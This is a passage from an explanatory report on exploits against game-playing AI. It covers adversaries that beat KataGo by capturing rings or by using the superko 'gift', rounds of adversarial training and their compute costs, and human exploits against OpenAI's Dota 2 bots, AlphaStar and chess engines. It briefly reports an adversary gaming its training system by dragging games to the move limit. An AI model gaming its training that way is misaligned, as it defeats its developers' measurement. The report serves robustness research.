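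The guarantee for idealised self-play doesn't apply to KataGo, because its training doesn't compute best responses and uses a moving window of recent games rather than the average of every strategy it has ever used. If no successful attack on a ring comes up in those games, playing many more won't necessarily produce one.

Czarnecki and colleagues claim in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such circles become rarer as skill rises. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the variety of strategies that can beat one another in a circle. The spinning top narrows towards its upper end, so rankings should become more consistent near perfect play. If KataGo were close enough to perfect play, few opponents could beat it and still lose to much weaker players.

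The attacks cast doubt on this claim. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic-adversary, and the cyclic-adversary beats KataGo, so the circle includes both a superhuman program and a novice-level opponent. The general shape described by Czarnecki and colleagues may still hold, because KataGo may be far below perfect play and most pairs of strong players may still follow a consistent ranking. But being stronger than every human is evidently not enough to make such circles disappear.

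Self-play may not be the only cause of the flaw. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it badly misjudged rings and lost 70% of its games from the ring openings. Some losses may have come from weak play in general, but its large errors in predicting ownership suggest the same kind of mistake. Large, vulnerable rings are very rare in both human games and ordinary self-play, so self-play may preserve the error without being needed to create it.

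A commenter in the discussion where Wu proposed his explanation suggested how network design and self-play could interact. If a network can't learn a general rule for rings but can learn to avoid them in one corner, an attacker could move to another corner, and training there might make the network forget the first defence. Repeating this could produce a cycle of attacks and defences even with plenty of examples. This is a possible mechanism, not an observed cause of the original flaw.

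### Why search only partly helps

If search reaches a position where the network's mistake is obvious, it can correct the network's estimate. A little search was enough to correct the mistake in the early-pass trick. But a ring may remain on the board for many more moves, and the network can repeat its error in every position until just before the capture.

The network also proposes the moves to search. If it rates a ring as safe, moves that fill the ring's liberties will look pointless and tend to receive few visits. If the attacker needs two such moves and each gets 5% of the visits at its turn, 2,500 out of a million visits would reach the capture, ignoring visits lost on KataGo's replies. If the attacker needs four, only about six would.

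Finding the capture barely changes the overall estimate at first, because the search averages results. If 2,500 visits return a certain loss and the other 997,500 return a 99% chance of winning, the average is still 98.75%. In a real search, KataGo would give the attacking moves more visits after finding that they work, so the estimate could fall quickly. But it might find the danger too late to save the ring.

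Wang and colleagues tested six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. KataGo had originally used 1,600 visits per move:

| Visits per move | Positions in which KataGo preferred a correct move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 of 6 |

In the remaining position, a million visits weren't enough, but 2.5 million were. These positions are a small, selected sample, but they show that the network's mistake can make even a short calculation very hard. Some traps are much harder: in five other positions, KataGo failed even with a billion visits. With unlimited search, it would eventually find the right move in any position, but unlimited search is impossible in practice.

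### Which explanations fit the evidence

The best-supported explanation is that networks learn shortcuts that work for ordinary groups but fail on large loops, and that training contains too few loops to correct them. This fits the results from edited positions, the effect of adding ring positions to training, and the failures of networks trained on both human games and self-play. Liberty-counting is a plausible shortcut for KataGo, but researchers haven't identified it inside the network, and the transformer may use a different one. In his later interview, Wu says people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

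Convolutional layers can't be the only cause, because a transformer has the same weakness, but the results for ResTNet suggest that a better network design could reduce it. Self-play can't be the only cause either if the network trained on human games makes errors for the same reason. A more direct test would be to train ResTNet and a comparable convolutional network through self-play, then train a new adversary against each. If rings were equally rare in both networks' training games but ResTNet was still much harder to exploit, that would be good evidence that its design helps.

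An explanation specific to loops also can't account for KataGo's early passes or for the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and no loop is involved. The rarity of such positions in training could contribute to all three flaws, but the particular mistake may differ in each case.

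## How far has training against the exploits fixed them?

Training has taught KataGo to beat the original cyclic adversary, but it hasn't made it safe from new ones. Researchers have since attacked three hardened KataGo networks and one that they hardened themselves. Each lost many games to a newly trained adversary, and most of these adversaries still won by capturing a ring of stones.

### Starting games from ring positions

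In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions that already contained a ring. They wrote these positions by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo still plays both sides, but because the ring is there from the first move, some games end with its capture, and those results correct the network's estimate. When Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, the developers added them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

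Playing without search, KataGo's May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the cyclic-adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website. The June 2022 network, which had never trained on positions from this attack, lost every game it played without search.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the cyclic-adversary, this time against the hardened network. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, so the true rate there could be from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

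The defence had helped somewhat, since the original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the older network. But moving the ring a few points along the board was enough to win nearly half the games against KataGo, though that change would make little difference to a person who understood the danger.

### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage exploration, they started one adversary from an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings. This gift-adversary won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, eight times as many as they estimate it needs to be superhuman.

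The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. A simplified version needs three points in a row, A, B and C. The adversary's stones surround A and B, KataGo's stones surround C, and KataGo already has a stone on B.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays A | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
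| The adversary plays C and captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo plays B and captures one stone (illegal) | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the rule forbids KataGo's recapture. The adversary can then play B itself, which makes A an eye. If the adversary's group already has another eye, it now lives.

Even without the superko rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the gift, because recapturing would restore the old position with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed. KataGo can defend simply by playing C at the start, which connects the stone on B to its other stones.

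*Positional adversarial training*, another page by the team, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo put its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it first offered the adversary two stones, which was still harmless, and it kept offering them. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on, giving it the stones would save its dead group. KataGo gave them up at move 344, made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

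Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that its predictions don't vary with the superko rule, although the rules are part of its input. The choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also occur fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. His best guess is that the network learned from these cases that the shape is safe, and also treats it as safe in the rare case where it isn't.

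Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo's input also marks any move that superko makes illegal. But the marking probably doesn't help before the gift, because the recapture only becomes illegal two moves later. A search two or three moves deep can find the problem, which is presumably why the attack is much less effective beyond about 1,024 visits.

The gift-adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when KataGo used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions the adversary creates. Those networks probably had the flaw already, and the adversary had only learned how to reach such positions against the December 2023 network. If an exploit fails against another program, that is therefore only weak evidence that the program lacks the flaw.

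Tseng and colleagues also had to stop the adversary from exploiting the training system, which ended games at a move limit and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights, and it could have learned to stall in positions that would count as wins at the limit but lose if played to the end. Counting unfinished games as losses cut the share of unfinished games from 59% to 22%. The researchers then penalized unfinished games more heavily than the worst possible ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped dragging games out.

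### Narrower and larger rings

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days. Over several months, they kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network, so they call it the continuous-adversary. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

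This adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked many variants of the attack, leaving fewer that still worked. This would also help explain why Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this adversary's attack by hand.

KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The new positions took effect faster than the first ones in 2022 and 2023, when KataGo needed several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate.

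Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, the resulting big-adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It makes a larger, oblong ring. They stopped training because KataGo's search had come to need too much compute, though the adversary's win rate was still rising.

These results don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. At 65,536 visits, the big-adversary also did better than the continuous-adversary against the December network, winning 35% of games compared with 27%, with about a quarter as much extra training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous-adversary had by chance settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. Each win rate therefore depends on both how vulnerable KataGo was and how well one training run happened to go.

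### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If every defence leads to a new attack, a developer could try to run through the attacks in advance. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic-adversary. Each round had two stages:

1. **Defence.** KataGo trains with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stops when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
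2. **Attack.** The researchers freeze the improved KataGo and train the adversary against it until the adversary wins most games at a chosen amount of search or uses up its budget.

KataGo now played against the adversary itself instead of starting from hand-written positions. This method requires no knowledge of Go, but KataGo needs more games to learn the same amount because it has to play through the opening each time. The share of adversarial data was a compromise, since in preliminary tests a much larger share often made KataGo considerably worse at ordinary Go, while a much smaller share slowed its progress against the adversary.

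In each round of training, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries were very bad at ordinary Go, and it remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

Every new adversary found another way to capture a ring. In the second round, the adversary put a very large group inside the ring. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversaries staked out their own territory and let KataGo invade and cut off the inner group. The seventh and eighth adversaries built kos into that group, and the ninth used a small diamond shape. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's defences didn't carry over reliably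 from one attack to the next.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary had never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits.

Partway through the experiment, the defence looked more successful than it was. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversaries did poorly once KataGo had 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary also beat the KataGo networks from those rounds, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on attacks they couldn't improve. If the experiment had ended after one of those rounds, KataGo might have seemed nearly safe, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker's training went badly.

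The extra training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 107 Elo points. This is small compared with the final network's estimated lead of 1,140 points over the highest rating any human had reached.

### New attackers against the final network

The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of KataGo, an advantage that an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final network.

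They started the atari-adversary from the same early checkpoint as the gift-adversary. A group is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo forms a long ring. The ring contains bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect by playing next to that stone. The adversary waits until the ring is nearly out of liberties and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which fills a liberty the ring needed, and loses the ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

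Tseng and colleagues trained the stall-adversary starting from the finished cyclic-adversary. The stall-adversary passes on its first few turns and then builds a different ring. When it passes as Black, KataGo could also pass and win immediately because of the komi, but a setting prevents this. Without the setting, the attack stops working when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think that training without the setting would probably have produced some other ring attack.

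Both adversaries did well at 512 visits, winning 81% and 91% of their games respectively. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%.

Searching more than KataGo helps the adversaries, which use 600 visits, but it doesn't account for most of their wins against KataGo at 512. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search used by these two and the gift-adversary while leaving KataGo at 512 visits. The three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

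The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that iterated training helped, but they don't rule out that an outsider could beat the final network at that level. The original cyclic-adversary's win rate against deep search jumped late in training, and Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict whether more training would have produced a similar jump here. The ninth adversary also shows that some strategies still beat the final network when it searches deeply.

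Iterated training may also have covered more kinds of ring than the hand-written positions did. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. The continuous-adversary, which had trained against that KataGo, won only 5% against the final network from the nine rounds. However, the ninth adversary had more training overall, which may explain part of the difference.

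### What each attack cost

The table compares the attacks. Extra training is the amount added to the adversary's starting checkpoint or, for the ninth adversary, to the adversary from round 8. The last column is all the compute used to produce an adversary divided by all the compute used to produce the network it attacked.

| Adversary | Network attacked | Win rate | Win rate with more search | Extra training (GPU-days) | Share of victim's compute |
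|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | June 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| Retrained cyclic | May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 | 13% |
| Gift | December 2023 | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply beyond 1,024 | About 1,700 | 6% |
| Continuous | December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| Big | May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |
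| Ninth round | Final network of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 | 26% |
| Atari | Final network of the nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 | 5% |
| Stall | Final network of the nine rounds | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 211 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the original adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The 10% figure here comes from Tseng and colleagues, whose estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher because it accounts for the larger searches KataGo used later in training.

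Tseng and colleagues use these costs to define training-compute robustness. For a program $\pi$ with a fixed amount of compute per move, this is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\text{compute used to train } \sigma \;:\; \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\},$$

where the adversary $\sigma$ may use no more compute per move than $\pi$. At $p = 0.5$ the adversary has to win half its games. The cost of doing so can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$, because a second copy of $\pi$ would win half of them. Nobody can test every possible way of training an adversary, so an experiment can only give an upper limit.

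At 4,096 visits, beating the undefended network from scratch takes at most about 750 GPU-days of training, by which point the original adversary was already winning 65% of games. For the May 2024 network, the big-adversary puts the upper limit at 3,671 GPU-days, counting all its earlier training. Hardening may therefore have multiplied the compute needed to attack KataGo from scratch by around five, although both true figures could be lower. An attacker who already has the 2023 adversary needs only the last 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

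### Why cheap repairs haven't been enough

In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training KataGo and 5,114 training the adversaries, 18 times as much. This seems to conflict with the small percentages in the table, which suggest that attacking is cheap. The two comparisons measure the defender's costs differently. The 282 GPU-days include only the repairs, while the percentages include everything that went into the network. For the final network, the total breaks down as follows:

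| Part of the total | GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training the June 2022 network | 21,681 | 77% |
| Training the adversaries it practised against | 6,332 | 22% |
| The nine repairs | 282 | 1% |

The ninth adversary took 7,337 GPU-days to train, including the training of the adversaries it was developed from. That is 26% of the compute used to train and repair KataGo, but 26 times the compute used for the repairs alone. Most of KataGo's total went into making it good at Go, long before anyone tried to protect it from rings.

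Repairing a known flaw takes much less compute than finding a new one. On average, a repair took 31 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 568. If both sides had to continue indefinitely, this would favour the defender.

The defender's repairs protect against little beyond the attacks already found. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can look for it after the defender has frozen the program. To find exploits first, the defender has to train adversaries too. After nine rounds of this, which took more than 5,000 GPU-days, the final network still lost to the last adversary.

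KataGo's own defence used even less compute. The main training run used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.08% to 0.3% of this went into games that started from ring positions, those games directly used about 15 to 55 GPU-days. KataGo's developers had enough compute to do much more, but the nine rounds suggest that adding games wouldn't be enough unless they also contained new kinds of attack.

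Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck in their experiment, so they suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate a variety of them. They also suggest letting the program update while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, instead of assuming the program is frozen. Other proposals would replace ordinary self-play with training methods that search for exploits automatically.

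### KataGo since May 2024

Wu says in his Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position.

He attributes the repeated failures to the many ways rings and the groups around them can vary. He expects an adversary to find one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and keep exploiting them, since it can win without finding others. Fixing those leaves the others in place, which fits the sequence of attacks from 2023 to 2024.

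The May 2024 network is the latest with published results against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo had already begun releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them because that would have required adapting their software first. In April 2026, the project added another very strong large network and began using it for self-play.

A bigger change came on 29 July 2026, when KataGo's developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformer networks. They describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and planned to use them for self-play in the main training run once enough volunteers had upgraded. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, has switched to the strongest of these networks and reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei doesn't mention rings,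 and KataGo could get better at reading fights in general but remain vulnerable to the exploit.

No one appears to have published a test that trained an adversary against KataGo's transformer networks. Earlier experiments don't settle whether such an adversary would succeed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable but had never been trained on ring positions, while Ju and colleagues tested their more resistant mixed network only against an old attack.

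KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks are probably still vulnerable to a new attack, since all three earlier hardened KataGo networks that researchers attacked were. It is much less certain that such an attack would win most of its games at high visits. Against the hardened KataGo networks, only the big-adversary won more than half its games at 65,536 visits, and the two new adversaries that attacked the final network from the nine rounds almost never won at 4,096 visits.

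## What exploits did players find in the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs?

A machine found the ring attack on KataGo and people then copied it, but Dota 2 players found exploits themselves by playing OpenAI's programs over and over. In 2017 they found several ways to beat a bot that had just defeated top professionals one-on-one, and in 2019 one team beat its five-player successor ten times in a row. There is much less evidence from StarCraft II, and it comes from a single live game.

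### Dota 2 and its one-on-one version

Dota 2 is a computer game for two teams of five players, who each control one character called a hero. The teams have bases in opposite corners of a map, joined by three paths called lanes, which are guarded by defensive towers. Both bases regularly send out waves of small soldiers called creeps, which walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Players earn gold and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. They can see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base.

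In the one-on-one version, two heroes meet in the middle lane, and a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. This was an established format, and OpenAI used the standard tournament rules, though Vice's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Bot Defeats Top Dota 2 Player at The International* called it pared-down and very far from the real game.

### Beating the 2017 bot

OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot learned by self-play, and its designers listed a few dozen item combinations it could use in training. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that successive versions won 26 of 27 games against six current and former professionals in the week of The International, the annual world championship.

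The one loss was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand stores charges when nearby enemies use abilities, and its owner can spend them to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it would normally have won, then healed himself with the wand. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand.

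OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the training list. Three days later another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot now attacked from outside its opponent's field of vision, which keeps the wand from gaining a charge. OpenAI's team hadn't known about this rule. They don't say that the new training games caused the change, but one would expect it from a bot practising against wands.

Sumail lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version and went 2–1, presumably winning two games. OpenAI was updating the bot almost daily, so the professionals had little chance to study any one version.

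The public had more practice. At an event during The International, players played more than 1,000 games against the bot and tried to win by any means possible. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types:

- **Leading the creeps away.** The player goes behind the bot's front towers, to where its creeps appear, and gets them to give chase. By doing this with every wave, the player ends up running around the map with dozens of creeps behind them. The bot's tower has lost its support and is gradually worn down.
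- **Buying speed.** The player starts with two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, that make their hero much faster than the bot's. This allows a quick first kill, and the player then has to use that head start to get a second.
- **Winning the first exchange.** The hero in these games has an attack called a raze, which hits a small area a fixed distance away. Several very good players landed three to five razes in quick succession and killed the bot before it had gained a level.

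The first method is the clearest exploit because the player hardly has to fight. The third is closer to outplaying the bot, since it takes precise aim against an opponent that reacted in 67 milliseconds. Some odd tactics failed. One player tried to distract the bot with couriers, the animals that deliver items, and lost.

OpenAI gave no win rate for any of the three exploits, so it is unclear how reliable they were. OpenAI said that fixing them would be similar to fixing the problem with the wand, but it didn't report doing so, and the team moved on to the five-player game.

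OpenAI also used a more general remedy, which was to increase the random variation in the bot's training. One tester had been beating the bot consistently, and began to lose after the variation was increased (OpenAI, 2018). The variation applied to properties such as the heroes' health, speed and starting level. It forced the bot to practise in situations that ordinary self-play wouldn't produce, without anyone having to work out what the tester was doing.

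Dozens of professionals practised against the bot in the months after the championship. *Open AI Five*, a set of seminar slides by Kollortz (2019), dates the first professional win by normal play to 7 September. If that is right, players found the exploits about a month before a top player won without one.

### The match against OG

OpenAI Five, the five-player program, lost several public games before it beat the world champions, but none of those defeats is evidence of a repeatable exploit. In August 2018 it won an exhibition 2–1 against very strong players. OpenAI (2018) says the humans won the third game after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the program, and that the program's own estimate of its chances before the game started was 2.9%. Later that month it lost to two professional teams at The International.

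OpenAI then trained the program for much longer, and on 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rules allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and barred both sides from using items that let a player control several units at once.

OG came with ideas about the program's weaknesses. In the first game, one player chose Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, and another used his hero to cut creep waves, killing the enemy's creeps before they could join the fighting. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that the game was close early on, but that the program won once the two teams started fighting as groups. Within ten days another team was winning repeatedly with a plan that included both invisibility and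 creep-cutting. OG's ideas therefore seem to have been sound, but the team had at most three games to make them work.

The professionals may not have prepared much either. A commenter in a Reddit discussion started by the writer gwern pointed out that they had no reason to practise a 17-hero version of Dota 2 when real tournaments offered prize money. That makes the result weaker evidence of how the program would have done against a champion team that had studied it.

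### Four days open to the public

Beating one team didn't show whether OpenAI Five was exploitable, so from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let anyone play it online in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) said beforehand that it had known the one-on-one bot would be exploitable, but didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the OG match, fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, players' slang for an unsporting trick.

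The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams, which gives the often-quoted win rate of 99.4%. But Berner and colleagues record that people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0% of the remaining 4,117.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first humans to beat the bot were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won after 459 games, a little over six hours in. Some people accused them of cheating.

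The program didn't learn from any of these games, and OpenAI almost certainly used the same frozen version throughout. During the event, nadipity, an OpenAI team member answering questions on Reddit, relayed a colleague's explanation that OpenAI had exported a frozen model a few days earlier. According to the colleague, a newer model was available, but OpenAI would "probably" not switch to it because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported afterwards that every team had faced the same version, and that players responded by repeating whatever had worked.

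### The plan that won ten in a row

One team accounted for ten of the 42 losses. The other 28 winning teams shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. According to GamesBeat, teams that won at least once had a 24% win rate, so they usually lost about three games for every win. Most of these wins could have come from strong teams having a good game.

Ten in a row needs another explanation. A team with an even chance in each game would manage it about once in a thousand attempts, and almost every other team's chances were far worse than even. The winners had a consistent plan, which ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes. It is a press report and not an account by the players themselves. The plan had four parts:

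1. **Avoid group fights.** OpenAI Five was exceptionally good at fighting with all five heroes together. The players split up and attacked buildings in different lanes, a tactic called split-pushing.
2. **Cut the creep waves.** Buildings in Dota 2 have a protection that makes them much tougher when no enemy creeps are near. The players killed the program's creeps before they reached the human base, so its heroes could do little damage to the buildings even when nobody was there to defend them.
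3. **Use invisibility.** The players turned invisible to escape ambushes, and also to reach buildings, attack them and get away. The program hadn't learned to deal with this.
4. **Rush the Ancient.** The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they could destroy it before the program reacted.

This plan fits the definition of an exploit better than anything else from the Arena. It avoids the program's greatest strength and relies on the program repeating the same failure to respond, game after game.

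The adversary that beat KataGo was certainly a weaker player than KataGo in general, but it is less clear that the people who beat OpenAI Five were weaker than that program. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five in competitive games had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI had put a team rated 5,500 at the 99th percentile. The results would form a circle only if the team with ten wins lost to an opponent that OpenAI Five beats. OG might well have been such an opponent, but no source records a match between OG and that team.

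### Why the program didn't adapt

OpenAI Five was weak against invisible heroes in Dota 2 partly because fixed, hand-written scripts chose what its heroes bought. Players usually counter invisible heroes by buying consumable items that reveal them, but OpenAI Five couldn't decide to buy more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", as ONE Esports reports. He thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility itself.

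Missing information caused other mistakes. The program received data from the game's software instead of a picture of the screen, and that data left out some things that people can see. For example, it left out Shrapnel, an ability that rains projectiles on an area, so the program's heroes would walk into the area and leave only after they started losing health. Similarly, they could detect Fissure, which puts a temporary wall across the map, only when their path changed unexpectedly. Missing information doesn't explain KataGo's mistakes, because its network receives the whole board.

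Self-play probably contributed as well. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. If those versions all preferred to fight as a group, the program would have had little practice against a team that avoided group fights. This explanation is less certain than the one involving the scripts, because OpenAI varied the heroes and items in training and its team said the program's strategies were more varied than they looked.

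After the Arena, Brockman concluded that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from. That seems fair, because only one team made its plan work reliably, and it had to coordinate five people. Irpan was also right, in that within four days players found a strategy the program couldn't handle.

### How people found it so quickly

The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games to find an exploit, while the Dota 2 community needed 7,257 games and the players at the 2017 event needed just over 1,000. According to GamesBeat, the Arena games against humans totaled 10.7 years of game time. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of self-play a day, so it played that much in about an hour.

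People needed so few games because they already knew a lot about Dota 2. Split-pushing is the standard human answer to a team that moves as a group, as a commenter in gwern's discussion had explained before the Arena opened. Players also used Reddit and Discord to share the weaknesses they noticed, so each team could start from what others had learned. The cyclic-adversary had no such knowledge, though it found something that human players had apparently missed for years.

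Players in the Arena also had less access to the program than KataGo's attackers did. They could request games on OpenAI's servers for four days but had no grey-box access. The ten-win team's success shows that playing games can be enough to beat a program repeatedly when it stays the same between games.

The restricted rules make it hard to say how well the plan would have worked in the full game. The same commenter complained that the 17 available heroes didn't include the ones best suited to split-pushing. With all 117, the players could have used those heroes, but the program would also have trained against them.

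Nobody can repeat the experiment now. OpenAI retired the program from competition in April 2019 and closed public access when the Arena ended, partly because each update to Dota 2 would have required more training. It then trained a second version from scratch, Rerun, which beat the original in more than 98% of games. Rerun may have had the same weakness, since it was trained through the same kind of self-play and never played against the public.

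### MaNa's win against AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played private matches against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, and won both 5–0. DeepMind showed these games in January 2019 and staged one more game live against MaNa, which he won. OpenAI noted that in 2018 its own program had also beaten good professionals in private and then lost in front of an audience.

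During the live game, MaNa used a transport to fly a few powerful ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and attacked. AlphaStar brought its whole army back to defend. MaNa loaded his units back up and left, then returned when the army had moved away again. Players call this harassment, and a good human opponent would normally leave a few defenders at home or build something that could shoot the transport down. AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could beat it.

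The version that lost had to move a camera around and choose what to look at, as people do, while the earlier versions that won received information about everything visible on the map at once. DeepMind described the losing version as a prototype and had trained it for seven days, about half as long as the versions that played in December. The December versions came from a league of programs that trained against one another, and the professionals faced a different one in every game.

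MaNa therefore played this version of AlphaStar only once. His manoeuvre worked several times in that game, which is good evidence that AlphaStar couldn't counter it properly that day. We don't know whether it would have won him a second game or worked against the versions that beat him in December. The mistake could have come from the camera, the shorter training or a flaw common to all the versions, and one game isn't enough to tell which.

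## What exploits have worked against chess engines?

Players found repeatable ways to beat strong chess engines long before anyone attacked KataGo. These methods, known as anti-computer chess, still worked against the top engine of 2008. Researchers have since found many positions that modern engines misjudge. An opponent can use such a position only if it can arise in a real game and the engine then makes a mistake that matters.

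### Plans beyond the search horizon

A chess player wins by checkmate, attacking the enemy king so that it can't escape. Players usually count a pawn as worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The engines of the 1990s and 2000s searched sequences of moves to a limited depth and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula that depended heavily on these piece values.

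A danger beyond the engine's search depth didn't affect its score. Suppose an engine looks eight moves ahead for each side, while its opponent prepares an attack that needs 12 quiet moves before it threatens anything. Every line the engine examines ends before the threat appears, so it may spend those 12 moves on something irrelevant. Closed positions, in which the two sides' pawns block each other, suit such plans because little can happen quickly.

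An engine could also make things worse by delaying a loss. If it was going to lose a bishop at the end of its search, it might give up a pawn first, because capturing the pawn took the opponent a move and pushed the loss of the bishop past the search's depth limit. The search then counted only the loss of the pawn, but the engine went on to lose both. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

In 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against the engine Deep Fritz 7 by playing cautiously for small, long-term advantages. In a later game he sacrificed a piece for an attack, but the engine defended well and he resigned. The match ended 4–4.

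### Scoring a fortress as a win

A fortress is a position in which one side is behind in material but the other can't break through. An engine that relied on counting material would score a fortress as winning for the side with more material, and could search for a long time without finding a line that changed that score.

That error does no harm if the game simply ends in a draw. It becomes costly because of the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose an engine is ahead by 4 points in a blocked position, and the only way to restart the count is a pawn move that loses the pawn:

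| Engine's choice | Engine's score | Actual result |
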